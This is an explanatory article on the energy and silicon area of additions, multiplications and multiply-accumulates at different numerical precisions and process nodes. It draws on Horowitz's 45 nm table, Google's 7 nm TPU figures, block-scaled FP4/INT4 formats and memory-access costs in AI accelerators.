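# Energy and chip area per arithmetic operation at different numerical precisions

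## What the standard figures say and where they come from

Adding or multiplying two numbers on a chip takes a small amount of energy, and the circuit that does it takes up a small area of silicon. Both depend heavily on how many bits the numbers have. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes roughly a fifteenth of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit integers in the same manufacturing process. Chip designers use such figures to choose which number formats their hardware will support, and people also cite them in arguments about why processors for neural networks have become more efficient. Most of the commonly cited figures come from "Computing's Energy Problem", a talk that the Stanford electrical engineer Mark Horowitz gave at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2014. Google engineers published updated figures for a newer process in 2021.

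### Numbers, operations and units

An integer format stores whole numbers at an even spacing. A signed 8-bit integer covers −128 to 127. A floating-point format works like scientific notation in base 2, with a sign, an exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and a significand, which holds its digits. The first digit of a binary significand is almost always 1, so the format leaves it out and the hardware puts it back. FP32, the usual 32-bit format, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 stored significand bits, for a full significand of 24 bits. FP16 has 1 sign bit, 5 exponent bits and 10 stored significand bits, for a full significand of 11. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give more precision. FP16 reaches 65,504 with about three decimal digits of precision, and FP32 reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸ with about seven.

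Most of the arithmetic in neural networks consists of weighted sums. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara et al., 2016) describes neurons as basically multiply-accumulators. A multiply-accumulate (MAC) multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Chip specifications count each MAC as two operations, so a chip rated at 100 trillion operations a second performs 50 trillion MACs a second.

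The accumulator is the adder and register that hold the running sum. It is usually wider than the multiplier's inputs because a product has more digits than its factors and rounding errors build up over a long sum. For example, according to Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, Google's second-generation AI chip multiplies BF16 numbers (a 16-bit format with FP32's exponent and an 8-bit significand), keeps every digit of the product and adds in FP32. The energy and area figures for one MAC therefore often combine a multiplication in one format with an addition in another.

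The energy of a single operation is measured in picojoules (pJ), which are trillionths of a joule, or femtojoules (fJ), which are thousandths of a picojoule. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 1 pJ each draws a kilowatt.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length such as 45 nm or 7 nm. The length once described something on the chip, but according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), since around 2014 the numbers have been marketing values unrelated to the size of any structure. Horowitz's figures are for 45 nm, which was already several years old when he spoke.

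### Why Horowitz counted energy

When a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, starts his 2023 slides *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* with the formula for the energy this takes, E = ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, chipmakers relied for decades on lowering the voltage to save energy.

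In 1974 Robert Dennard showed that shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor α (less than 1), and lowering the voltage by the same factor, lets a chip do more work for the same power. Capacitance scales by α and the square of the voltage by α², so the energy per switch scales by α³. The same area holds 1/α² as many transistors, each switching 1/α times as fast. The product of these three factors is 1, so power per unit area stays constant. With α = 0.7, a typical step from one generation to the next, each switch takes about a third of the energy, and the same area holds twice as many transistors, which switch 1.4 times as often.

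This stopped when the voltage could no longer fall. A transistor that runs on a low voltage also needs a low threshold, the voltage at which it turns on, and a low threshold makes it leak current when it is off. According to Shape of Code, this becomes a problem at around 1 volt, and there is a second limit: the insulating layer under the transistor's gate leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick. Jouppi dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson, Horowitz and colleagues, 2016) explains that with V fixed, the energy per switch falls by α at best. The 0.7 step still doubles the number of transistors, but using them all, even at an unchanged clock speed, now takes 1.4 times the power.

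Heat limits how much power a computer can use. *ISSCC Keynote* (Lipsky, 2014), an EE Times article on the talk, reports that Horowitz put the limit at about 100 watts for desktops and servers, 30 for laptops and 1 to 3 for phones, "which means that all computing systems are power limited". Operations per second equal watts divided by joules per operation, so once power is capped, a computer can run faster only if each operation uses less energy. That is why Horowitz tabulated energy per operation. He called for specialised silicon and better algorithms.

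By his figures, an FP32 multiplication and addition together take 4.6 pJ, so 100 watts could power about 22 trillion such pairs a second. An 8-bit integer multiplication with a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.3 pJ, so 100 watts could power about 330 trillion of those pairs a second. Real chips fall far short of both rates because fetching instructions and data also takes energy, usually more than the arithmetic.

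### The 45 nm table

The energies below are Horowitz's, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives the corresponding supply voltage as 0.9 V. The areas come from a different source, although a slide in Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) shows them beside the energies.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) | Area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 36 |
| 16-bit integer add | 0.05 | 67 |
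| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 137 |
| FP16 add | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| FP32 add | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 7,700 |

The operation that uses the most energy uses about 120 times as much as the one that uses the least, and takes up about 210 times the area. Each row covers only the arithmetic, not processing the instruction or reading the numbers from memory. The energy of a multiply-accumulate (MAC) is the sum of the multiply and add rows. Dally adds them this way elsewhere in the same slides, where his 1.5 pJ for a half-precision multiply-add at 45 nm matches the FP16 multiply (1.1 pJ) plus the FP16 add (0.4 pJ).

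### Why wider numbers cost more

An integer adder works column by column, as in addition on paper. Each bit position has a small circuit that takes one digit from each number and a carry from the position to its right, and produces a digit and a new carry. Doubling the number of bits doubles the number of these circuits, so energy and area grow in proportion to the width. Fast adders have extra gates that work out the carries ahead of time, which pushes the growth slightly above linear. In a forum post, *How cheap are ALUs really?*, Ivan Godard of the processor company Mill Computing passed on a rule of thumb from its hardware engineers that the power for an N-bit addition grows roughly as N·log₃N. The figures in the table are closer to linear. From 8 to 32 bits, a factor of 4, energy rises 3.3 times and area 3.8 times, where N·log N would give 6.7. Dally also treats energy as linear in width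 and uses about 1 fJ per bit as a current figure. Horowitz's additions use between 3 and 4 fJ per bit, in an older process and at a higher voltage.

For multiplication, energy and area grow with the square of the width. To multiply 1011 by 1101 (binary for 11 and 13) on paper, one writes a row for each digit of the second number, either a copy of the first number or a row of zeros, shifts each row one place further left, and adds the rows. Four digits make four rows of four, or 16 one-digit products. A hardware multiplier forms all the rows, called partial products, at once and sums them in a large array of adders. The array handles 64 one-bit products at 8 bits and 1,024 at 32 bits. Many designs use Booth encoding, which reads several digits of one factor at a time and so produces fewer rows. Godard gives N²/4 instead of N² for a multiplier with Booth encoding, which is a reduction at every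 width but still grows with the square. Dally summarizes the effect of precision on a slide, which says that smaller data makes movement cheaper and "math cheaper²".

The integer rows fit the square rule well. The rule predicts a 16-fold increase from 8 to 32 bits, while energy rises 15.5 times and area 12.4 times. The energy match is less certain than it looks, because the 8-bit value is printed as 0.2 and could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the true ratio anywhere from about 12 to 21.

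For floating-point multiplication, the relevant width is that of the significand, because the exponents need only a small integer addition. Under the rule, going from an 11-bit to a 24-bit significand should multiply area and energy by (24/11)², or about 4.8. In the standard figures, area rises by a factor of 4.7 but energy by only 3.4. Some shortfall is expected because the circuits that handle exponents and rounding do not grow with the square of the significand width.

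Floating-point addition is the row that surprises people. An FP32 addition takes nine times the energy of a 32-bit integer addition and, going by the areas, thirty times the silicon, though it adds only 24 digits and not 32. The reason is that the digits have to line up first. Take a decimal example with four-digit significands, 9.973 × 10² plus 4.561 × 10⁰:

1. Compare the exponents. They differ by 2, and the first number is the larger.
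2. Align. Shift the smaller number's digits two places to the right, so that it becomes 0.04561 × 10².
3. Add the significands: 10.01861 × 10².
4. Normalise. The sum has two digits before the point, so shift it one place right and raise the exponent: 1.001861 × 10³.
5. Round to four digits: 1.002 × 10³.

Each step needs its own hardware. The alignment shifter must be able to move the digits by any distance up to the full width of the significand. It uses a series of layers, each as wide as the number, that shift by 1, 2, 4, 8 places and so on. Godard puts the power of a shifter at about N·log₂N, more than that of an adder of the same width. Normalising can take more work than in the example. When two nearly equal numbers have opposite signs, most of the leading digits cancel, and the circuit must count the leading zeros and shift left by that many places, which requires a second large shifter.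 Rounding may add 1 to the last digit, and the carry can run the whole length of the number and force another normalisation. Further logic handles zeros, infinities and invalid results. At the energy per bit of integer addition, a 24-bit addition would take about 0.075 pJ, which is under a tenth of the 0.9 pJ in the table. The rest is used for aligning the digits, normalising, rounding and handling special cases.

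An FP32 multiply takes more energy and area than a 32-bit integer multiply, even though it multiplies only 24-bit significands. The table lists 3.7 pJ and 7,700 µm² for it, while the square rule gives 1.7 pJ and about 2,000 µm² for the 24-bit part. Floating-point multiplication needs no alignment, and its product is never more than one place out of position, so the remaining hardware is an exponent adder, a one-place shift and a rounding step. These do not obviously account for the difference, and part of it may come from differences in how the designers built the integer and floating-point units. The square rule works for scaling between integer widths or between floating-point widths, but not from integer to floating point.

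### Who produced which figures

Only the energies in the table are Horowitz's. Dally credits them to the 2014 talk and says that the areas are synthesis results for the 45 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, with floating-point units from DesignWare, a commercial library of ready-made circuits. In synthesis, design software turns a description of a circuit into a list of gates and adds up their sizes, so the areas are software estimates, not measurements of a finished chip. Hubara and colleagues reproduced Horowitz's arithmetic and memory energies in 2016 but gave no areas.

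They also omit 16-bit integer addition. Dally's slide gives 0.05 pJ for it, but the origin of that figure is less clear than that of the other eight. It may come from a second document by Horowitz, since *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) lists his "Energy table for 45nm process" separately from the talk. Dally's memory rows also differ from the 2016 reproduction. He gives 5 pJ for reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory, while Hubara and colleagues give 10 pJ for 64 bits, which is the same energy per bit.

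The energy and area figures have separate origins, so the table is not a reliable basis for estimating power density. Energy divided by area is 0.7 to 0.9 fJ per square micrometre for every integer row, but only 0.2 to 0.7 for the floating-point rows. The difference could be a real property of floating-point units, whose shifters are partly idle, or the energies and areas could belong to different designs.

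Area also depends on what the designer optimized for. *FPMax* (2016) describes two FP32 multiply-add units in the same 28 nm process. One occupies 0.018 mm² and runs at 1.36 GHz, and the other occupies 0.0081 mm² and runs at 910 MHz. The table doesn't list speed targets, so a factor of two is a fair margin for any single area in it.

Hubara and colleagues call the energy figures "rough numbers". *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* calls them "energy measurements", which is probably an overstatement. The figures remain in everyday use. Jouppi showed Horowitz's slide in June 2025, with a note that an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ.

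A comparison with the smaller *FPMax* unit gives an idea of how rough Horowitz's figures are. That unit draws 17 milliwatts at 910 MHz and 0.9 V, or about 19 pJ per multiply-add. Horowitz's figures for a multiplication and an addition sum to 4.6 pJ at the same voltage, even though they are for an older process that should need more energy. Even at its most efficient setting, the *FPMax* unit uses about 7 pJ. Its figures include leakage and the whole working unit, including the registers between stages. Horowitz's may well leave some of that out, so they are better read as a lower bound on the energy a complete arithmetic unit uses.

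The other check comes from researchers close to Horowitz. Pedram and colleagues list energies for 45 nm taken from placed-and-routed designs, in which software had also positioned the gates and drawn the wires between them. Their 16-bit integer multiplication takes 0.62 pJ, where the square rule applied to the 2014 table gives about 0.8. Their 64-bit floating-point multiplication takes 20 pJ, where the rule gives 18. The additions agree much less well. Their 16-bit integer addition takes 0.18 pJ, against 0.05, and their 64-bit floating-point addition takes 5 pJ, where scaling in proportion to the significand gives 2. So the multiplication figures agree to within about 30 per cent, but the 2014 table's addition figures could be too low by a factor of two or three. This matters little in an FP32 MAC, where the addition takes a fifth of the total energy. In an 8-bit MAC with a 32-bit accumulator,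 it takes a third. If the true figure for that addition were 3.6 times higher, as it is for 16-bit integers, the MAC would take almost 0.6 pJ instead of 0.3.

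## Estimating the cost of an operation in another format or process

Horowitz's table has no figures for processes newer than 45 nm, or for BF16 and the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that AI chips now use. One can estimate the cost of an operation on a newer chip by starting from figures for the nearest process, adding the cost of the multiplication to that of the addition that follows it, and using a circuit model for formats that no table lists.

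### Process and voltage

*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi et al., 2021), a Google paper on the company's AI chips (TPUs), gives energies for a 7 nm process. It keeps most of the arithmetic rows from Horowitz's table and adds BF16.

| Operation | 45 nm (pJ) | 7 nm (pJ) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer add | 0.03 | 0.007 | 4.3× |
| 32-bit integer add | 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.3× |
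| BF16 add | – | 0.11 | – |
| FP16 add | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5× |
| FP32 add | 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.4× |
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 | 0.07 | 2.9× |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 | 1.48 | 2.1× |
| BF16 multiply | – | 0.21 | – |
| FP16 multiply | 1.1 | 0.34 | 3.2× |
| FP32 multiply | 3.7 | 1.31 | 2.8× |

The average reduction over these rows is a factor of 2.9. McLellan (2021), in *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs*, gives 2.6 for the whole update, which also covers memory, and notes that the energy per unit length of wire fell by less than half.

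Rounding explains some of the unevenness. The two tables print so few digits that the 8-bit addition could have improved by anything from 3.3 to 5.4 times. Rounding does not explain why FP32 multiplication improved more than 32-bit integer multiplication. The FP32 operation takes more energy than the integer one at 45 nm but less at 7 nm. Using a table row for the right process, where one exists, is better than applying an average. Dividing every 45 nm figure by 2.9 would give 7 nm estimates that are 28 per cent too low for 32-bit integer multiplication and almost 50 per cent too high for 8-bit addition.

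Scaling by the node's name gives much worse results. The ratio of 45 to 7 is 6.4, so if the names were real lengths, energy would have fallen by a factor of 6.4 at a fixed voltage and by a factor of about 270 under Dennard's original rules.

Supply voltage can affect the energy of an operation more than the process does. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) describes a small Nvidia test chip, made in a 5 nm process, that runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so each switch in the same circuit takes 5.2 times as much energy at 1.05 volts as at 0.46 volts. The clock also rises over that range, from 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz. Running at the lowest voltage would therefore require almost twelve times as many circuits for the same throughput, which is a strong reason not to run a data-centre chip that way.

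Dally reports an efficiency of 95.6 trillion operations per joule for this chip at 0.46 V, with 4-bit inputs of which half are zero. That is 10.5 fJ per operation, or 21 fJ per MAC. By the voltage rule, the same MAC would take about 80 fJ at 0.9 V, the voltage of Horowitz's table. The zeros also reduce the energy, because multiplying by zero switches few transistors. The 21 fJ figure differs from those in the 7 nm table in process, bit width and probably voltage, so comparing them directly would combine the effects of all three.

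There appears to be no public table of energies by format for 5 nm or later processes, so the 7 nm rows are the nearest starting point for current chips. They probably overstate the energy somewhat. Dally attributes a total gain of 2.5 to 3 times to the process steps from 28 nm to 4 nm, so the gain after 7 nm is unlikely to exceed a factor of two.

### From single operations to a multiply-accumulate

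At 7 nm, the rows for a BF16 multiply (0.21 pJ) and an FP32 add (0.38 pJ) give a total of 0.59 pJ per MAC with BF16 inputs and an FP32 sum.

| Inputs | Running sum | 45 nm (pJ) | 7 nm (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | 4.6 | 1.69 |
| FP16 | FP32 | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| BF16 | FP32 | – | 0.59 |
| 8-bit integer | 32-bit integer | 0.3 | 0.10 |

An FP32 MAC takes about 15 times the energy of an 8-bit integer MAC at 45 nm and 17 times at 7 nm, although the energy of each operation fell about threefold. Rounding alone could put the 45 nm ratio anywhere from 13 to 18, so the agreement is partly luck, but ratios between formats carry over between processes better than absolute energies do. A comparison of formats can therefore use either column, while an estimate of a chip's power needs the column for that chip's process.

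Comparing figures from different columns is a common error. Horowitz's 4.6 pJ for FP32 is 46 times Google's 0.10 pJ for 8-bit integers, but a factor of 2.7 of that saving comes from the newer process rather than the lower precision.

People also forget to count the accumulator. A BF16 multiplication takes less than a sixth of the energy of an FP32 multiplication, but a BF16 MAC takes more than a third of the energy of an FP32 MAC, because both include the same FP32 addition. That addition accounts for almost two-thirds of the BF16 total. Google's engineers kept the FP32 addition for the sake of software. Jouppi explains that FP16 had too little range, while BF16 with FP32 sums gave the same results as existing programs and still saved multiplier hardware. Integer sums also need extra width. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers can reach 16,384, so a thousand such products can add up to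 16 million, which takes 25 bits with the sign.

Neither table has a row for FP8 or FP4. The energies of the three floating-point multiplications at 7 nm are within 3 per cent of 0.07 + 0.00215p² pJ, where p is the number of significand bits. Extending this formula to shorter significands gives about 0.10 pJ for FP8 in its E4M3 form (4 exponent bits and a 4-bit significand) and 0.08 pJ for FP4. Both estimates are more likely too high than too low, because most of each is the fixed 0.07 pJ, which comes from formats with wider exponents.

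Adding 0.38 pJ for an FP32 sum would bring the FP8 MAC to 0.48 pJ, hardly less than BF16. The method stops being useful here because the matrix units of AI chips, which multiply whole blocks of numbers per instruction, can add many products together before normalising the result. Each product then accounts for only a share of the energy of a full FP32 addition, and estimating that share requires a model of the circuit.

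### How block scaling works

Very narrow formats also need scale factors to extend their range. The E2M1 form of FP4 has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one stored significand bit, and can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. A block-scaled format stores one scale factor for each small group of such numbers. The Open Compute Project's MX formats use groups of 32 and a scale that is a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses groups of 16, an FP8 scale that need not be a power of two, and one more FP32 scale for the whole array. Each group's scale takes 8 bits, which brings MXFP4 to 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 to 4.5.

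The scales add little arithmetic, because they factor out of the sum. If one group holds numbers aᵢ with scale s and the other holds bᵢ with scale t, then

Σ (s·aᵢ)(t·bᵢ) = s·t·Σ aᵢbᵢ

so the hardware does all the multiplications and additions on the narrow numbers and applies the scales once per group. Dally reports an energy overhead of 0.8 per cent for this kind of scaling on the 5 nm test chip, at 0.67 V and again with half the inputs zero.

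The narrow numbers inside a group can be integers instead of floating-point numbers. *Adaptive Block-Scaled Data Types* (Cook, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the values 6, 18, 36 and 42. For FP4 the scale is 42/6 = 7, and dividing by it gives 0.86, 2.57, 5.14 and 6. These round to 1, 3, 6 and 6, which multiply back to 7, 21, 42 and 42. For integers from −7 to 7 the scale is 42/7 = 6, and all four values are recovered exactly. Floating point suits a group with one large value better, because FP4's values are packed closely near zero while the integers are evenly spaced. For 2, 4, 10 and 42, FP4 gives 3.5, 3.5, 10.5 and 42, and the integers give 0, 6, 12 and 42.

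### The case for block-scaled integers

In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared integer and floating-point formats on energy, chip area and accuracy. They defined integer counterparts to existing floating-point formats, such as MXINT8 for MXFP8 and NVINT4 for NVFP4. Their energy and area estimates are for matrix units of equal throughput, scaled so that MXFP8 equals 1.

| Format | Energy | Area |
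|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 1 | 1 |
| MXINT8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| NVFP4 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| NVINT4 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The advantage of integers comes from the additions. In the model, an 8-bit integer multiplier has 8² = 64 cells, and an FP8 multiplier only 4² = 16. But FP8 products need a shifter to align them for addition, and integer products don't. The shifter has n·log₂n cells, where n is the width of the aligned number. Covering the whole range of E4M3 would take 38 bits, but the model caps n at 24, so each product needs about 110 shifter cells. For FP4, n is 10 and each product needs about 33. Cells of different kinds differ in size and energy, so these counts show where the extra energy and area come from, but not how large they are.

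Chen and colleagues count the multipliers, the adders, one FP32 accumulator per group and the circuit that applies the scales. They take the energy and area of each cell from a library for a TSMC process and assume that every cell switches equally often. They leave out registers, wires, layout effects and the conversion of numbers into the narrow format. Including registers and wires would add energy and area to both kinds of format and might well bring the ratios closer to 1.

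For rough absolute figures, one can assume that an MXINT8 operation takes 0.10 pJ, the same as an 8-bit integer MAC at 7 nm. MXFP8 then takes about 0.16 pJ, NVFP4 0.09 pJ and NVINT4 0.05 pJ. Any of these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

Published energies, including these, often come from software, although people quote them as chip measurements. *MFSA* (2026) comes a step closer to a chip by reporting energies for a placed-and-routed matrix unit, which uses 3.68 pJ per operation in FP32 and 0.45 pJ in FP4. This is only an eightfold reduction, although the FP4 significand has a twelfth as many bits. The same circuits serve every format and peak power stays between 1.72 and 1.89 watts, so the saving comes from fitting more operations into each cycle. A circuit that handled only FP4 would probably save much more energy, so an estimate for a single-format unit does not transfer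 to one that supports many formats.

Power measured on a finished chip can be converted to energy per operation only if we also know how many operations the chip completed per second in the same test. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports that an Nvidia GB203 chip drew 16.75 watts in FP4, about 39 in FP6 and about 46 in FP8. A format can draw less power merely because the test kept the chip less busy.

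At 8 bits, Chen and colleagues have strong evidence that the integer format, MXINT8, is more accurate than the floating-point format, MXFP8. They converted 12 language models, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, from BF16 to each format and measured how far the probabilities that each model assigned to the next word moved from the original's. MXINT8 stayed closer on all 12. Both formats have the same number of bits, but MXFP8's E4M3 encoding uses four of them for an exponent, and much of the range that this provides goes unused in a group of 32 numbers that share a scale. Across the weights, activations and gradients of one 8-billion-parameter model, rounding noise was 40.35 decibels below the signal for MXINT8 and 31.50 for MXFP8, so MXFP8 had nearly eight times the noise power. Models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained in MXINT8 ended with almost the same loss as in BF16.

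The comparison depends on the crest factor, which is the largest value in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square value. According to Chen and colleagues' theory, MXINT8 beats MXFP8 below a crest factor of 7.55, and three-quarters of the arrays they examined had an average crest factor of 2.96 or less in groups of 32. When a whole channel shared one scale, the corresponding figure was 11.97, so integers were at a disadvantage before block scaling. The thresholds are much lower at 4 bits, at 2.04 for MXINT4 against MXFP4 and 2.39 for NVINT4 against NVFP4.

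When Chen and colleagues converted the numbers without any other change, the 4-bit integer formats did worse than their floating-point counterparts on all 12 models. They then applied a random Hadamard rotation, which multiplies each group of numbers by a matrix that spreads any large value across the group. A matching rotation of the weights cancels the first in the final product. With rotation, NVINT4 did better than NVFP4 on all 12 models, but MXINT4 still did worse than MXFP4 on all 12.

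The 12–0 result for NVINT4 overstates its lead, because rotation made NVFP4 worse on most models and is optional. If each format is used with or without rotation, whichever works better on each model, NVINT4 and NVFP4 win six models each in Chen and colleagues' results. Cook and colleagues' results slightly favour integers. On three Qwen3.5 models, average accuracy over five tasks was 63.8 per cent for NVINT4 with rotation and 63.3 for NVFP4 without it, against 65.7 for the BF16 originals. Rotation also takes some computation, which Chen and colleagues' cost model leaves out. At 4 bits, the main argument for integers is therefore their estimated energy and area.

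### Nvidia's choice of floating point

Nvidia has moved the other way. The table gives dense throughput, which counts only multiplications that the chip performs. The Blackwell rows come from an Nvidia technical brief, as quoted in *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026), an audit of INT8 support. The row for Rubin, the next generation, comes from Nvidia's HGX specifications, which mark it as preliminary.

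| GPU | FP8 (trillion operations/s) | INT8 (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 4,500 | 150 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 250 |

Between the B200 and the B300, INT8 fell from the same rate as FP8 to a thirtieth of it, and on Rubin it is a seventieth. Nvidia's figures for whole racks of 72 GPUs show the same cut, from 720 quadrillion INT8 operations a second in the GB200 version to 24 quadrillion in the GB300. Both are sparse figures, which count skipped multiplications by zero as if the chip had performed them. The dense figures are half as large. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) compares a dense FP8 figure of 4.5 quadrillion for the B200 with a sparse one of 10 quadrillion for the B300, so the rate appears to double.

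Nvidia does not appear to have given a reason for the cut. Its technical account of Blackwell Ultra describes matrix units optimized for FP8, FP6 and NVFP4 and does not mention INT8. It reports that dense NVFP4 throughput rose from 10 to 15 quadrillion operations a second, and that NVFP4 often comes within about 1 per cent of FP8's accuracy in 1.8 times less memory. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia sacrificed the performance of INT8 and FP64, the 64-bit format of scientific computing, for this gain. That is plausible because both generations have 208 billion transistors in the same process, so extra FP4 circuits had to replace something.

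Nvidia's removal of most of its plain INT8 capacity is limited evidence against Chen and colleagues, because Nvidia never offered MXINT8, the block-scaled version that did well in their tests. Their estimates also compare a unit built for integers with a unit built for floating point. A company whose customers already run models in FP8 and FP4 would have to add integer circuits to the floating-point ones, and would need chip area for both.

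Existing INT8 models can still run on the B300's BF16 units, because BF16's 8-bit significand can represent every 8-bit integer exactly. By Nvidia's figures, the B300's BF16 rate is about 15 times its INT8 rate, but only half the B200's INT8 rate. The loss is greater for programs that need exact integer sums. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, asks Nvidia to restore the B200's INT8 unit as part of a design for reproducing FP64 results on chips with little FP64 hardware.

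Other manufacturers still build fast integer units. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) measured INT8 matrix multiplication on Apple's M5 Max at 1.8 to 2 times the speed of FP16. Such a chip can also run models stored in MXFP4. Every FP4 value is a multiple of 0.5, so doubling the values gives integers no larger than 12, which an INT8 unit multiplies without rounding.

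## Working out what lower precision gains for a whole chip

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. This instruction overhead can take far more energy than the multiplication. Lower precision reduces the energy used for arithmetic but does little to reduce the overhead, so the saving for a whole chip depends on how much arithmetic each instruction does.

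### Instruction overhead

Dally gives the overhead on a GPU as 30 pJ per instruction in a 45 nm process and compares it with the energy used for arithmetic in four instructions.

| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as printed |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 MAC | 1.5 | 2000% |
| Four FP16 MACs | 6 | 500% |
| FP16 matrix instruction (64 MACs) | 110 | 22% |
| INT8 matrix instruction | 160 | 16% |

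With one MAC per instruction, an FP32 MAC takes 34.6 pJ, of which 4.6 pJ is arithmetic and the rest overhead. An FP16 MAC takes 31.5 pJ, so halving the width saves only 9 per cent. This assumes the same overhead for both formats, although fetching narrower operands would take a little less energy. The FP16 matrix instruction uses 140 pJ, including overhead, to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or about 2.2 pJ per MAC. If a matrix instruction did the same work in FP32, each MAC would take about 5.1 pJ, so switching to FP16 would save 57 per cent.

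The first two percentages in the table are the overhead divided by the arithmetic, and the last two are the overhead divided by the total. If divided by the arithmetic, the overheads of the matrix instructions would be 27 and 19 per cent. In a talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally puts the overhead at 11 per cent for current GPUs.

He also says there that instruction overhead is 100 times higher on a CPU, which would be 3,000 pJ. One of Dally's earlier slides gives 250 pJ for an instruction on an ARM processor in a 28 nm process. The difference in process cannot account for a gap that large. Even at 250 pJ, though, a 16-bit integer addition, at 0.032 pJ, is only about 0.01 per cent of the total. The width of the numbers therefore hardly affects the energy such a processor uses, unless one instruction handles many of them.

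### Google's first TPU

Google's first TPU, which entered service in 2015, combined low-precision arithmetic with very little overhead. Its matrix unit is a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 units that each perform an 8-bit MAC. The chip loads the weights into the grid first, then passes the inputs from one unit to the next. According to Jouppi, this arrangement, called a systolic array, reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

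Google's engineers justified 8-bit integers by noting that multiplications take about 6 times less energy and area than in FP16, and that additions take 13 times less energy and 38 times less area. These ratios come from the 45 nm tables. The addition ratios overstate the TPU's savings, because it adds its products in 32-bit accumulators. A whole MAC with a 32-bit integer sum uses 5 times less energy and 7 times less area than one in FP16. At the 45 nm areas, 65,536 of these integer units would occupy 27 mm², and the same number of FP16 units would occupy 197 mm². Both would be smaller in the TPU's 28 nm process.

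The TPU drew about 40 watts and peaked at 92 trillion operations a second, which works out to 0.87 pJ per MAC. Horowitz's figures give 0.3 pJ for the arithmetic in an older process, so arithmetic probably used no more than about a third of the chip's energy, even at full speed.

Google reported that its TPU delivered 41 to 83 times the performance per watt of a contemporary CPU server, but the CPU was running almost everything in floating point. The engineers had converted one network to 8 bits on the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times faster. They estimated that a similar speedup on every network would have reduced the TPU's advantage to between 12 and 24 times. Most of the gain therefore came from the chip's design rather than the number format, although the design also relied on the small size of 8-bit units.

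Arithmetic takes up an even smaller share of the area on later TPUs. From TPUv2 to TPUv4i, matrix units filled 8 to 11 per cent of the die, according to Google's 2021 paper on the TPUv4i. Halving their area would shrink the die by about 5 per cent. Much of the rest of the die is memory and the wiring that carries data to the matrix units.

### Memory and data reuse

The same Google paper updates Horowitz's memory energies. These are for reading 64 bits.

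| Memory | 45 nm (pJ) | 7 nm (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 KB on-chip (SRAM) | 10 | 7.5 |
| 32 KB on-chip (SRAM) | 20 | 8.5 |
| 1 MB on-chip (SRAM) | 100 | 14 |
| Off-chip DDR memory | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Off-chip HBM2 memory | – | 250–450 |

The off-chip rows are for memory from the same period as each process. The sevenfold fall for the 1 MB memory doesn't match the trend for the smaller memories, and may reflect a different design as well as a newer process.

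Fetching a byte from HBM, the stacked memory that AI chips use, takes 31 to 56 pJ by these figures. An 8-bit MAC takes 0.10 pJ at 7 nm, so the chip has to use an 8-bit weight 300 to 600 times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as fetching the weight once. For BF16, it is 100 to 200 times. Narrower formats need more reuse because fetch energy falls in proportion to the width, while multiplication energy falls faster.

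Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, write the energy of a task as

E = N·e + Σ Nᵢ·eᵢ

where N is the number of operations, e the energy of each, Nᵢ the number of bytes that the chip reads from or writes to memory level i, and eᵢ the energy per byte at that level. In their worked example an operation takes 0.5 pJ and a byte from off-chip memory takes 100 pJ. With their assumptions about reuse on the chip, memory and arithmetic take equal energy at about 350 operations per off-chip byte. At that point, halving the energy of the arithmetic saves only a quarter of the total.

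Memory transfers and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long a task takes, but their energies add. A chip can therefore run its multipliers at full speed and still spend most of its energy on memory.

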